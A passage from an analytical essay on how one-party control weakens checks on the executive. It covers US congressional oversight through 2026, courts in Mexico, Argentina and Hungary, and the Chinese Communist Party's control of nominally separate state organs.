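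MacDonald and McGrath (2016) raise a different objection in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, which examines why Congress holds so many oversight hearings under unified government. They argue that a party that has just won the presidency inherits years of agency decisions it dislikes. Reversing them by law is slow, but a hearing can press agency heads, who are now allies, to change course using the discretion they already have. In the early 1980s, for example, President Reagan's appointee sharply reduced enforcement at the agency that polices job discrimination. In 1993, Democrats who wanted to restore that enforcement could press for it in hearings without passing a new law.

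MacDonald and McGrath studied hearings from 1947 to 2010 and estimated that a chamber held about 85 more days of oversight a year in the first Congress of a newly unified government than when unified government had lasted longer. That increase is more than a quarter of the 292-day average, and they couldn't distinguish it statistically from the increase under divided government. It was larger the longer the other party had held the White House. In a second data set, committees in newly unified governments concentrated on agencies whose outlook was close to their own.

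This helps explain the many A grades in 2009–10, after eight years of George W. Bush. But much of this oversight concerns the previous president, so it does little to check the one in office. Such a burst has also been hard to find since then. When Republicans took over in 2017 after eight years of Barack Obama, a similar rush of hearings should have followed, but only one House committee earned an A. Perhaps the same work now happens through private contacts with agencies or through executive orders.

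Committees need staff as well as a motive to conduct oversight. A former House committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of hearings took perhaps a hundred hours of staff work. Reynolds and Maehr cite research in which the effect of divided government on oversight disappears for committees with few staff.

### How much Congress leaves to the executive

Congress can also restrain a president in advance by writing detailed laws that leave agencies less to decide. Writing such laws takes time and expertise, and legislators may get the details wrong. Leaving the details to an agency saves Congress that work, but the agency may use its freedom for purposes Congress dislikes. That risk matters more when the president's aims differ more from those of Congress.

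In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied more than 250 major laws from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. They found that Congress gave the executive more discretion under unified government than under divided government. When government was divided, Congress attached more conditions, such as reporting requirements and deadlines, and was more willing to delegate to bodies less under the president's control, such as independent commissions.

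A law that leaves the details to an allied president usually outlasts the alliance, even if trusting the president was sensible at the time. Suppose a unified Congress gives the president broad power to restrict trade in an emergency, and a later Congress controlled by the rival party wants to take it back. The president can veto the repeal, and Congress rarely musters the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The effects of a few years of unified government can therefore last long after voters have ended it, and a count of hearings would not show them.

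### What hearing counts leave out

A rise in hearings under divided government may mean that Congress has begun to do its job, or that one party is using hearings to attack the other. In *Congressional oversight and electoral accountability*, Bussing and Pomirchy (2022) use a theoretical model to show why the two are hard to tell apart. In the model, partisan legislators always investigate, because they want to punish the executive whether or not it did wrong. Legislators who care only about real wrongdoing sometimes hold back for fear of looking partisan. If Congress resembles the model, voters learn the least from some of the legislators who investigate most.

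Hostile hearings can still bring out facts. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) recruited current and former congressional staff to compare 183 exchanges between members and witnesses from the House and Senate oversight committees between 2007 and 2010, when the presidency passed from Bush to Obama. The staff judged which exchange in each pair was more confrontational and which focused more on checkable facts. When a president of their own party took office, members became much gentler with witnesses but sought and presented about as much factual information as before. Confrontational exchanges were, if anything, slightly more informative than polite ones.

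On this evidence, sharing a party with the president changes how members are willing to treat witnesses more than what they want to know, so their own judgment seems to survive fairly well. However, the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate fall in information. The raters could also assess only hearings that took place, so hearings that a friendly chair never called could not lower the scores. The House Oversight Committee, one of the two committees in the study, received its F in the second half of this period.

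Researchers would ideally compare the wrongdoing that Congress exposed or stopped with all the wrongdoing that occurred, but nobody knows the total. Counts of hearings can show that party control changes how much Congress investigates, but not how much it should investigate. Some of the hearings that disappear under unified government would probably have had little value. The Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* gives the example of a House panel that Republicans created in 2023, under a Democratic president, to investigate the "weaponization" of government. The panel could look into any part of the executive branch, and its founders required only a final report.

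### The Congress of 2025 to 2027

In July 2021, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, led by James Comer, cited the Lugar grades in complaining that Democratic oversight "stops during a Democrat administration" (House Oversight Committee, *ICYMI*, 2021). By 2025, Comer chaired the committee and a Republican was president.

The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Releases Oversight Committee Accomplishments for 2025* reports more than 50 hearings that year. The achievements it lists include exposing former President Biden's use of an autopen, holding the mayors and governors of "sanctuary" jurisdictions to account, and "debunking" a Democratic "hoax" against President Trump. Other hearings concerned public broadcasters and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Comer ratchets up House Oversight tempo with GOP control of Washington*. Much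 of this resembles the retrospective oversight that MacDonald and McGrath described, and some of it targeted officials outside the federal government.

Immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minnesota in 2026. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reports that violent incidents in immigration enforcement largely went without congressional oversight during Trump's first two years back in office. Democrats published a list of hundreds of alleged abuses and held a field hearing in Texas, but without a majority they couldn't compel anyone to testify.

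Kurlowski and Knotts write in *Democrats in House poised to investigate the Trump Administration* that the Republican Congress "ignored" its power to investigate for two years. That is a little too strong, since Republicans used the power often, though seldom against the administration in office. The Democratic House of 2021–22 also devoted its most energetic inquiry to a former president of the other party. But that inquiry, by the January 6 committee, concerned an attack on Congress itself, which would have justified an investigation under almost any party arrangement. The Lugar grades and the Brookings count both end in 2022, so it is hard to tell whether oversight of the sitting president fell further in 2025–26 than under Biden.

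Congress also passed few laws in 2025. Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025) cites a *Washington Post* count of 38 bills passed by December 22, the fewest in the first year of any modern presidency. By then Trump had signed 224 executive orders that year, compared with 52 in 2017 and Biden's 76 in 2021. A majority that is content with what the president does by executive order has less need to legislate, even though unified government is supposed to make legislating easier.

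Republicans did resist Trump on some matters. During the 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025, he pressed Republican senators to abolish the filibuster, the rule under which most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and they refused. Some may have acted out of the loyalty to the institution that Madison hoped for, but the rule also protects each senator's bargaining power and whichever party is in the minority, as Republicans will be from January 2027. The same fall, a few Republican senators voted with Democrats against some of Trump's tariffs.

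The clearest defeat concerned the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a bill to release them, but four Republicans joined the Democrats to reach the 218 signatures needed for a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the House floor. The Independent reports that the Senate then passed the bill by unanimous consent and Trump signed it. So a few dissenters can force disclosure if they side with the opposition, but it is harder to make the executive obey. Democrats maintain that the Justice Department improperly withheld or blacked out many of the records, while its leaders deny protecting the president. Republicans still controlled the committees that could have pursued the dispute.

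### A new test in January 2027

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and they also won control of the Senate. They will take over in January 2027 with the same president in office. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, summed up his plans for the administration as "LAWYER UP". Democratic staff told NPR that they would examine Epstein, immigration enforcement and the Trump family's business interests.

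More hearings would only weakly support the party thesis, because almost everyone expects them and there are other explanations for an increase. Two years of events have gone unexamined, and Democrats campaigned on corruption. The columnist Byron York, in a piece listed in RealClearPolitics' *House Democrats Signal Investigation Targets* (2026), expects some of the inquiries to be legitimate and others to be purely political.

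The inquiries' findings will be more informative. If committees obtain records of serious wrongdoing that Republican chairs had good reason to suspect but did not investigate, and if people outside the Democratic Party accept the findings, it will be hard to deny that the chairs' lack of a partisan motive did harm. If subpoenas turn up little beyond what was already public, Republican restraint will look more like a reasonable judgment that there was not much to find. If Democrats hardly investigated despite having every partisan reason to, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

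The administration may also refuse to cooperate. Officials declined to appear before House committees in several prominent cases in 2019 and 2020. *Democrats learned lessons about investigating Trump. Can they apply them this time?* (McDaniel and Lucas, 2026) reports that Democrats are drawing on that experience to get their requests answered. If they fail again, it will show that Congress's legal powers are weaker than they look on paper, even when Congress is motivated to use them.

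The party thesis would face a harder test if Democrats won the presidency in 2028 and kept Congress. If the chairs who are now preparing subpoenas pursued a Democratic administration just as vigorously from 2029, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. When the presidency last passed from a Republican to a Democrat, in 2021, House Democrats sent about two-thirds fewer oversight letters to the executive.

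## What happens to courts when one party keeps winning?

Levinson and Pildes's party thesis doesn't cover judges who never face voters, but such judges still have reason to be careful, because politicians can rewrite a law that a court has just interpreted, amend the constitution, cut the court's budget or impeach its members. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg listed nine such ways of attacking a court. Most require several offices to agree, which is much easier when one party holds them all.

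### Why judges are freer when power is split

In a simple model, a policy can fall anywhere on a line from 0 to 10, and a court's ruling sets its position. The president and the legislature can move it afterwards, but only if both agree, and each agrees only to a move toward the point it prefers.

Suppose the president wants 2, the legislature wants 8, and the court rules 6. The president would like to bring the policy down to 5, but the legislature would be worse off and refuses. The legislature would like 7, and the president refuses. The same thing happens with every ruling from 2 to 8, so the court can choose freely among them. If the court ruled 9, both would prefer 8 and could agree to overturn the ruling.

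Now suppose an election brings in a legislature that wants 3. Both it and the president would replace a ruling of 6 with 3, and only rulings between 2 and 3 would last. A judge who believes the right answer is 6 can rule 6 and be overruled, or rule 3, the closest ruling that will last. The election hasn't changed her legal powers or her opinion of the law.

The same logic applies to punishing judges. If removing a judge requires votes from two bodies, she is safe as long as one of them wants to keep her. Party cohesion matters here too, as the failure of Roosevelt's court-packing plan in 1937 showed.

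In the example, a judge who sincerely wants 2.5 will rule for a united government every time without feeling any pressure. This makes judicial independence hard to measure, because a court that always sides with the government may be afraid of it or may agree with it. Split power also doesn't make judges willing to oppose the government. Hilbink (2012) stresses that courts become powerful only if judges are willing, as well as able, to assert themselves in politically important cases.

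### Mexico under the PRI

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors held Mexico's presidency from 1929 to 2000 and both chambers of Congress until 1997. *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico* (Weldon 2012, a chapter first printed in 1997) describes a president who dominated both the legislature and the courts. Weldon attributed most of that dominance to three political conditions rather than to the constitution: the president's party controlled both chambers, its members voted as their leaders told them to, and the president was the acknowledged leader of the party. If any of these failed, the president would be left with the much more modest powers in the constitution. Mexican legislators could not run for consecutive terms, so they soon needed other jobs, which the party handed out.

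Mexico's courts started out with strong guarantees. According to Ríos-Figueroa's *El surgimiento de un poder judicial efectivo en México* (2004), the 1917 constitution gave judges life tenure and let Congress choose the Supreme Court. A 1928 amendment let the president nominate justices and replaced the whole Court. Another in 1934 swapped life tenure for six-year terms that matched the president's. Life tenure returned in 1944, but by then the Court's relationship with the president was settled, and it hardly changed for fifty years.

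Career ambitions also gave justices a reason to defer to the ruling party. Before 1994 they stayed an average of ten years, and many regarded the Court as a step toward a better political post, which the party could give or withhold. Life tenure does little to protect the independence of judges who hope to leave for political office. Domingo (2000) describes this co-optation alongside the constitutional amendments in *Judicial Independence*, and adds that the courts were useful to the regime because they supported its claim to govern under law.

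In 1994 President Ernesto Zedillo, of the PRI, gave the Supreme Court the power to strike down laws for everyone, not just for the person who had sued. Jodi Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2004) explains why a ruling party would do this. The PRI was losing control of states and towns and could no longer be sure of keeping the national government, and a strong court would be useful to it in opposition. But the reform also limited the court's new power. Finkel notes that under one of the two new procedures, challengers had only 30 days after a law's publication to contest it, so that procedure could not be used against older PRI laws. Striking down a law took eight votes out of eleven, so a law could stand even if seven justices thought it unconstitutional.

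### The same eleven judges

Zedillo nominated all eleven members of the new Court, and a Senate in which the PRI held 74% of the seats confirmed them. The same eleven were still serving in 2002, which makes Mexico an unusually clean test. Ríos-Figueroa collected 301 of their constitutional rulings and used the 261 in which the PRI was a litigant to estimate the chance that the Court would decide against it in each of three periods.

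| Period | Position of the PRI | Chance of a ruling against it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–97 | Held the presidency and both chambers | 7% | 2–16% |
| 1997–2000 | Had lost its majority in the lower house | 44% | 30–59% |
| 2000–02 | Had also lost the presidency and its Senate majority | 52% | 36–67% |

The jump came in 1997, when the PRI lost control of just one chamber. The last two ranges overlap heavily, so the figures don't establish a further rise after 2000. This pattern roughly fits the 0 to 10 example, because one unwilling partner is enough to block retaliation.

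On paper, the judges had full legal power throughout, and the party that appointed them didn't change. Ríos-Figueroa's *Fragmentation of Power and the Emergence of an Effective Judiciary in Mexico* (2007), the English version of the study, draws this lesson: "Something has to fill the gap between institutional design and effectiveness." He rules out popularity as what filled it, since on average only 28% of Mexicans expressed some or much confidence in the Court between 1996 and 2001.

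The main weakness of this evidence is that the PRI kept declining from 1994 to 2002, so anything else that grew steadily over those years would produce a similar pattern. A new court may need a few years to establish itself, and the opposition's lawyers may have learned to bring better cases. The timing of particular decisions gives a little more support to the link with the PRI's decline. In 1999 the opposition in Congress asked the Court to make Zedillo hand over bank records that might reveal illegal funding of PRI campaigns. The justices ruled in August 2000, a month after the PRI lost the presidency, and unanimously ordered him to comply, which he did. They had not merely become hostile to the PRI, since in September 2001 they also ruled unanimously against his successor, Vicente Fox of a rival party, holding that only Congress could decide whether Mexico observed daylight saving time.

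The Mexican rulings also bear on the third condition of a working check, an office's own judgment. In 2000–02, 91% of the Court's decisions against the PRI were unanimous. The eleven justices, all chosen by the PRI, could apparently recognize the party's violations once it was safe to say so. This suggests that decades of one-party rule had suppressed judges' motive to check the party more than their judgment, although Zedillo's justices were newcomers to the Court and their predecessors might have been different.

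### A longer record from Argentina

Argentina's Supreme Court has faced presidents with and without control of Congress, and several dictators. *Judicial Independence in Unstable Environments, Argentina 1935–1998* (Iaryczower, Spiller and Tommasi, 2002) examined 1,052 of the Court's decisions on whether national laws, decrees and other rules were constitutional. It predicted that justices would be most careful when the president had the votes to punish them. For most of that time, a president could enlarge the Court with an ordinary law, while impeaching a justice took a supermajority in both chambers.

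During democratic periods, the Court was about 12 percentage points more likely to uphold a rule when the president's party led both chambers than under divided government. The difference was 22 points when the party was also strong enough to impeach justices. The Court upheld 71% of national rules but only 47% of local ones, whose makers had few ways to retaliate.

These results have serious limits. No good record exists of what Argentine justices believed, so Iaryczower and his colleagues inferred each justice's politics from who had appointed them. The main model also predicts poorly. Given one rule that the Court upheld and one that it struck down, the model would correctly tell which was which about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers analyzed individual justices' votes and allowed for each justice's general leaning, the gap between unified and divided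 government in the main model shrank to between one and three points, though it was larger in some versions that covered fewer cases.

The gap was small for individual justices but large for the Court as a whole, which may mean that presidents got friendlier rulings mainly by changing who sat on it. Before Juan Perón's first presidency, 82% of justices left through death or retirement. Perón's government impeached four of the five sitting justices, and from then on only 9% left in those ways, while the rest resigned, were impeached, or were irregularly removed.

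Iaryczower and colleagues found that the Court treated military governments about the same as divided democratic ones. This doesn't fit the theory, which predicts that the Court would defer most to military governments, because a dictator can dismiss judges without anyone's approval. Gretchen Helmke, who studied Argentine courts from 1976 to 1995, offers a possible reason. Judges who expect a government to fall soon have cause to rule against it to impress the next one. If so, judges consider how long a party is likely to last as well as how many seats it has, and a dominant party gives them the least reason to try to impress a successor.

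### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico has since had another dominant ruling party, Morena. Its founder, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, won the presidency in 2018, and Claudia Sheinbaum kept it for the party in 2024. During López Obrador's term, the Supreme Court struck down several of his main projects, including the transfer of the National Guard to the army. In 2024 Morena and its allies won more than two-thirds of the lower house but fell just short of that share in the Senate. That September, an opposition senator supplied the missing vote for a constitutional amendment that cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. The amendment also required every federal judge to be elected by popular vote instead of appointed, with half elected in 2025 and the rest in a later vote.

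The opposition asked the Court to intervene. In November 2024 seven of the eleven justices were prepared to strike down parts of the amendment, but doing so required eight votes under a rule the PRI had written thirty years earlier.

About 13% of voters took part in Mexico's judicial election of June 2025. Three of the nine winners for the Supreme Court were sitting justices whom López Obrador had nominated, and a fourth had been his legal counsel. Hugo Aguilar, an Indigenous lawyer who won the most votes and became the Court's president, had worked for the government's institute for Indigenous peoples. Printed crib sheets listing whom to vote for had circulated before the election, and they included all nine winners. The electoral tribunal voted three to two against annulling the result because it saw no proof of who was responsible for the sheets. The new tribunal that disciplines judges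 may matter even more, because its decisions are final. Its first president, Celia Maya, had run for governor as a Morena candidate.

Defenders of the reform argue that the old judiciary was corrupt, that judges filled the courts with their relatives, and that politicians had always picked the justices in private. They say elections at least let the public take part. Sheinbaum has also argued that if she had only wanted to control the Court, she could have replaced all the justices at once, as Zedillo did in 1994. These points about the past are fair, but they are less convincing as a defense of the election itself, in which few people voted and voters faced long lists of names they didn't know. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries not to copy it.

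The winners have ties to Morena but could still rule against it. Zedillo's eleven justices were just as much one party's choice, and they became a check when that party weakened. On that precedent, the new Court's behavior while Morena is dominant will be a poor guide to what it would do if Morena lost a chamber. Lower-court judges, however, have more to fear than Zedillo's justices did, because they now have to stand for re-election and the disciplinary tribunal can remove them.

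### Hungary's slower route

Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament in 2010, which let it amend the constitution without other parties' votes. It kept the Constitutional Court but changed the nomination rules so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement, barred the Court from reviewing most laws on taxes and spending, and increased the number of judges from 11 to 15. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. Another amendment that year allowed the Court to review constitutional amendments only for whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and not for their content.

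Other changes by Fidesz kept judges in office longer. bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* lists pre-2012 rules that the new government has been restoring, including retirement at 70 and nine-year terms, which Fidesz had extended to twelve. Hungary holds elections every four years, so a judge who began a twelve-year term just before an election that Fidesz lost could serve through the next two elections as well.

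This gradually weakened the courts' legal power to check the ruling party, something Mexico's PRI had done before 1944 and American presidents with unified government seldom attempt. Each step had a precedent somewhere and could look like routine administration. The judges who remained from before 2010 were soon outnumbered, so the ruling party didn't need them to change their minds.

### Do the appointees outlast the party?

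*Hungary's parliament approves constitutional amendment to remove president* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, replaced him with a two-thirds majority of its own. The president, the prosecutor general and the head of the Constitutional Court were all holdovers from Orbán's time, and Magyar wanted them out of office.

President Tamás Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court to interpret the constitution. According to Daily News Hungary, seven of its 15 judges withdrew from the case, leaving fewer than the ten it needed to decide. On July 13 parliament ended his term by constitutional amendment. The vote was 139 to 6, and Fidesz boycotted it (Šaravanja, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*, 2026). Sulyok signed the amendment but complained in a statement that the presidency was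 no longer "any kind of check or balance" (Telex, *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate*, 2026). The prosecutor general resigned the same month under political pressure.

The same amendment brought back the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. According to ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, this ended the terms of four judges on September 1, including the Court's president, Péter Polt, a former Fidesz member of parliament and chief prosecutor. Parliament elected one Tisza nominee in July and five more in September, the five by 137 votes to 6, as ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports. Up to nine of the Court's 15 judges would still be from Orbán's time, so they could still outvote the newcomers.

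They haven't yet used their numbers to protect Orbán's other appointees. In August, when the Court had only one Tisza judge, it rejected the challenges to the amendment. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) explains that the Court treated the petitions as requests to review an amendment's content, which it isn't allowed to do. Fidesz had introduced that restriction to protect its own amendments. The judges may have just applied the law, or they may have noticed that the new government had enough votes to remove them too. Both explanations lead to the same ruling, so the theory of split power can't distinguish them here.

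Some people who wanted Orbán's appointees out disliked the method. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the government gave the public only five days to comment on the changes. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch thought President Sulyok was unfit for office but considered impeachment the proper way to remove him, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*. *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by contrast, defended the removal as an exceptional and temporary step, given Sulyok's partiality and his inconsistent response to earlier illiberal changes.

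Tisza's choices for the Court look less partisan than Polt. The five judges elected in September include a law professor, two senior judges and the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch. But one party again has enough votes to rewrite the constitution and choose the judges alone, and it has used a retirement age to clear seats. Fidesz did much the same to ordinary judges in 2012, when it lowered their retirement age from 70 to 62. The European Union's top court later ruled against the change.

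Hungary's highest officials stayed in office only a few months after their party's defeat because the winner had a supermajority. With an ordinary majority, Magyar could have passed laws and a budget, but Sulyok could have stayed until 2029 and Polt well into the 2030s. The coalition that defeated Poland's Law and Justice party in 2023 had only an ordinary majority. It couldn't amend the constitution or override a presidential veto, and two years later every judge on the Constitutional Tribunal was still someone the previous majority had chosen.

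## How did communist parties run state organs that stayed legally separate?

Fidesz needed two-thirds of the seats in parliament to fill Hungary's Constitutional Court with its own choices, and voters could take those seats away. Communist parties in power did not face that risk, and they chose who held every important state post. They still kept assemblies, cabinets, courts and prosecutors' offices as separate bodies with their own staffs and legal duties.

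### One power, several organs

Communist constitutions give all state power to an elected assembly instead of separating it among branches. The government, the top judges and the chief prosecutor answer to the assembly. This arrangement follows the doctrine of the unity of power, which holds that the people's power is indivisible and that branches that can block each other can also block the people. Karl Marx praised the Paris Commune of 1871 for being "executive and legislative at the same time", and Lenin adopted the idea.

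China still has this design. Its assembly, the National People's Congress (NPC), is "the highest organ of state power", and the NPC's *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024) defines the State Council, China's cabinet, as the NPC's executive body. Asia Society's *Security* (2024) explains that the Supreme People's Court cannot review whether laws are constitutional. The president also has no veto, so some checks that Americans take for granted never existed in Chinese law.

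The comparison with American branches is therefore narrow. Communist states have separate organs with separate legal duties, and some organs have a duty to check others. The assembly supervises the cabinet. The procuratorate, a prosecutors' office that in the Soviet tradition also monitors whether other bodies obey the law, can reject a case if the police have too little evidence. A court can acquit, and a higher court can overturn a conviction.

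In *Political-Legal Order and the Curious Double Character of China's Courts* (2019), the legal scholar Ling Li traces China's division of state organs to 1954. Until then the cabinet had in practice held executive, judicial and prosecutorial power, and Mao Zedong thought this made it harder for him to oversee state affairs. The 1954 constitution put the government, the courts and the procuratorates side by side under the assembly. The top court, the top procuratorate and the police ministry each reported directly to the party's Central Committee. Separating the organs probably strengthened Mao's control, because no single state body could now come between him and the others.

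The 1954 constitution also contained a promise that courts would answer only to the law. The 1982 constitution dropped that promise and instead protected courts from interference by the executive, social organizations and individuals, a list that Li notes does not cover the party.

### The leading role in the constitution

Article 6 of the 1977 Soviet constitution called the Communist Party "the leading and guiding force of Soviet society" and the nucleus of all state organizations. It gave the party no procedure for directing them, such as signing decrees or overturning court judgments. The party had already ruled for sixty years, so the clause, which lasted until 1990, mostly recognized a dominance that the party maintained by other means.

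Until 2018, China's 1982 constitution mentioned the Communist Party only in its preamble, according to *China's Political System in Charts* (Lawrence 2021). In 2018 the party had the National People's Congress add a sentence to Article 1 calling the party's leadership "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics". The constitution still doesn't explain how the party exercises that leadership.

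Ordinary laws have changed too. In *"Rule of Law" in a Party-State* (2015), Li could still write that no law passed by the National People's Congress (NPC) put the party above the state. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) now places lawmaking under the party's leadership. NPC Observer (2024), a site that follows the legislature, found a similar clause in all the major legislation of 2024.

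### Control over careers

The most important instrument was the nomenklatura, the list of posts to which the party made or had to approve appointments. Soviet party committees at each level kept such lists, along with files on suitable candidates. An assembly or a ministry made the formal appointment only after the committee had approved the candidate. "Nomenklatura" also came to mean the people who held those posts.

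China borrowed the nomenklatura system, and the party's Organization Department runs it. Li describes how the party moves officials from a single pool back and forth between party and state posts. All ambitious officials therefore depend on the same employer. A judge who offends the party by defending her court also damages her prospects in the ministries and the procuratorates. Madison wanted each branch to have a will of its own, but under this system one outside body chooses the leading members of every organ.

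The party also controls the National People's Congress. Lower congresses elect its nearly 3,000 delegates from party lists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), and the full congress has never voted down a nomination. Party members don't hold every seat; their share ranged from 54% to 77% in the first nine congresses, as Yan (2024) reports in *Party-Legislation of Legislating-Party in the Chinese Socialist Rule of Law*.

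The party also gives every post and institution a rank. A court can command institutions of lower rank but needs the party's help against equals. In 1999 the Supreme People's Court complained to the Central Committee that other state bodies were ignoring court orders, and that it couldn't make registries, banks and tax offices of equal rank help enforce judgments. The party circulated the complaint. Eleven years later, 19 party and state institutions signed a promise to cooperate, which Li compares to a gentleman's agreement.

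### Party groups and double posts

A party group is a committee of party members that sits inside a state organ and answers to higher party bodies. In a provincial government, it typically includes the governor, every deputy governor who belongs to the party, the head of the governor's office and one assistant governor. Provinces usually reserve one deputy governor's post for someone from outside the party, who may attend the group's meetings but can't vote.

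Under the Chinese Communist Party's charter, party groups discuss and decide major matters in their institutions. They decide by majority, and their members must then carry out the decision. Because those members are also most of the institution's leaders, most people at its formal meeting are already bound by the decision. Each group must also follow instructions from the party committee that created it. The Soviet party had groups inside elected bodies, but the Chinese party also has them in ministries and courts.

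Leaders who hold both party and state posts link the state organs at the top. Xi Jinping is both the party's general secretary and China's president. According to the Congressional Research Service, in March 2026 the party's second-ranking official was the premier and its third-ranking official headed the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. Both sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, a seven-member body that makes the country's most important decisions. The law requires the NPC to supervise the premier's cabinet, so the NPC's chairman was responsible for checking a higher-ranking colleague on policies the two had helped settle in the committee.

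Provinces and cities repeat the pattern. The local party secretary outranks the governor or mayor, and in many provinces also chairs the people's congress.

### Departments, prior approval and discipline

Communist parties also set up departments that covered the same fields as the ministries. The Soviet Central Committee had departments for agriculture and the defense industry, for example, so a minister had to satisfy party officials as well as the cabinet. In China the Ministry of Culture reports to the party's Publicity Department, which guides the media and ideological work.

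Chinese party bodies must ask their superiors for instructions before they make important decisions, and report lesser ones afterwards. The practice began in the late 1920s, when the party threatened to suspend funding to provincial committees that failed to report. The rule also binds state organs, because it binds the party groups that lead them. A top leader can answer a request with a handwritten note in the margin.

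In the legislature, this rule amounts to prior approval of bills. The NPC meets for about ten days a year, so its Standing Committee of roughly 170 members passes most laws. Between 1991 and late 2012, the committee's party group requested instructions on constitutional amendments and draft laws 35 times, or about 1.6 times a year. Since then, it has done so about eight times a year, according to figures Yan cites. The NPC Standing Committee (2015) reported to the congress that its party group "promptly requested instructions" on major issues.

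Discipline gives officials a reason to obey. The party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and its local counterparts send teams into state organs, where they attend the party leadership's meetings. The teams investigate disloyalty and failure to carry out policy as well as corruption. Even senior officials can be punished, and between 2022 and March 2026 the party expelled 12 of the Central Committee's 205 members.

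### The party body over each Chinese organ

| State organ | Main duties in law | Link to the party |
|---|---|---|
| National People's Congress | Makes laws, fills top posts, supervises other organs | Its chairman ranks third in the party, and the Standing Committee's party group takes instructions from the Central Committee |
| State Council | Runs the administration | The premier ranks second, and party commissions coordinate policy in fields such as the economy and foreign affairs |
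| Supreme People's Court | Hears appeals and issues binding interpretations of law | Commission for Political and Legal Affairs |
| Supreme People's Procuratorate | Prosecutes crimes and reviews lower prosecutors' cases | Commission for Political and Legal Affairs |
| National Supervisory Commission | Investigates public employees | Shares offices with the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, whose senior deputy head leads it |

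The Commission for Political and Legal Affairs oversees the ministries of public security, state security and justice. According to Asia Society, the minister of public security, who runs the police, is its deputy secretary, while the heads of the court and the procuratorate are ordinary members. The procuratorate and the courts are supposed to catch police mistakes, but their leaders rank below the head of the police on the commission.

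The party set up the commission in its present form around 1980, replaced it in 1988 during a short-lived attempt to withdraw from daily government, and restored it after the protests of 1989. Local commissions exist down to the county level. From 2002 to 2012, the central commission's secretary also sat on the Politburo Standing Committee. The last to do so, Zhou Yongkang, received a life sentence in 2015 for corruption and abuse of power. His successors have sat on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee.

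Much of the commission's work consists of settling disputes between state organs. After a revised criminal procedure law took effect in 1997, courts and procuratorates argued over how high the judges' bench should be and whether prosecutors had to stand when judges entered. The procuratorates said they had the same rank as the courts. The commission ruled that the bench could stand on a platform and that everyone would stay seated when the judges entered but rise for the judgment. A court or a legislature would normally settle such a question in the United States, but Li explains that in China only the party had authority over both sides.

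### A bill: the Civil Code

China's Civil Code of 2020 covers property, contracts, marriage and much else. The party's Central Committee called for it at a meeting in October 2014. The legal staff of the legislature's Standing Committee then led the drafting, together with the Supreme People's Court, the procuratorate, the justice ministry and two academic bodies. Professors from leading law schools also contributed.

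The party group of the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee took the civil code project to the Politburo Standing Committee in June 2016, August 2018 and December 2019. At all three meetings, which Xi chaired, the Politburo Standing Committee approved the group's requests in principle and gave instructions. The party leadership decided the overall approach, the order of work and the structure of the code. The drafts went to the full NPC Standing Committee for debate only after each of these meetings. In May 2020 the NPC passed the code by 2,879 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and Xi signed the order promulgating it.

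The party thus decided whether China would have a code and what its main parts would be, specialists wrote the clauses, and the congress and the president formalized the result. The debates in between had some substance. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill at three sessions, and its staff revise the text after public consultation. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025), the staff also consider the party leadership's views when revising, and the committee is unlikely to deviate from the leadership's decisions.

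Yan concludes that the party organized the drafting of China's Civil Code but did not write it, because party leaders depend on specialists to turn their wishes into workable law. That is probably right about most of the code's 1,260 articles. But Yan relies partly on official accounts that don't disclose what instructions the leaders gave, so we can't infer from them that the instructions were few. Leaders can also control a clause without drafting it, since drafters who expect to report to the Politburo Standing Committee can guess what it would refuse.

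### A court case: She Xianglin

Most Chinese court cases are ordinary disputes in which the party has no interest. In 1979 the party ended the practice of having its committees approve criminal judgments, but it kept the power to intervene in cases it considers important. Local political-legal committees can "coordinate" a case if police, prosecutors and judges disagree about it or it might affect public order.

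She Xianglin was a security guard in Hubei province whose wife disappeared in 1994. Police decided that a body found in a pond was hers, and he confessed under interrogation. A court sentenced him to death. The provincial High Court found the evidence insufficient and sent the case back in January 1995, so at that point the check between courts had worked.

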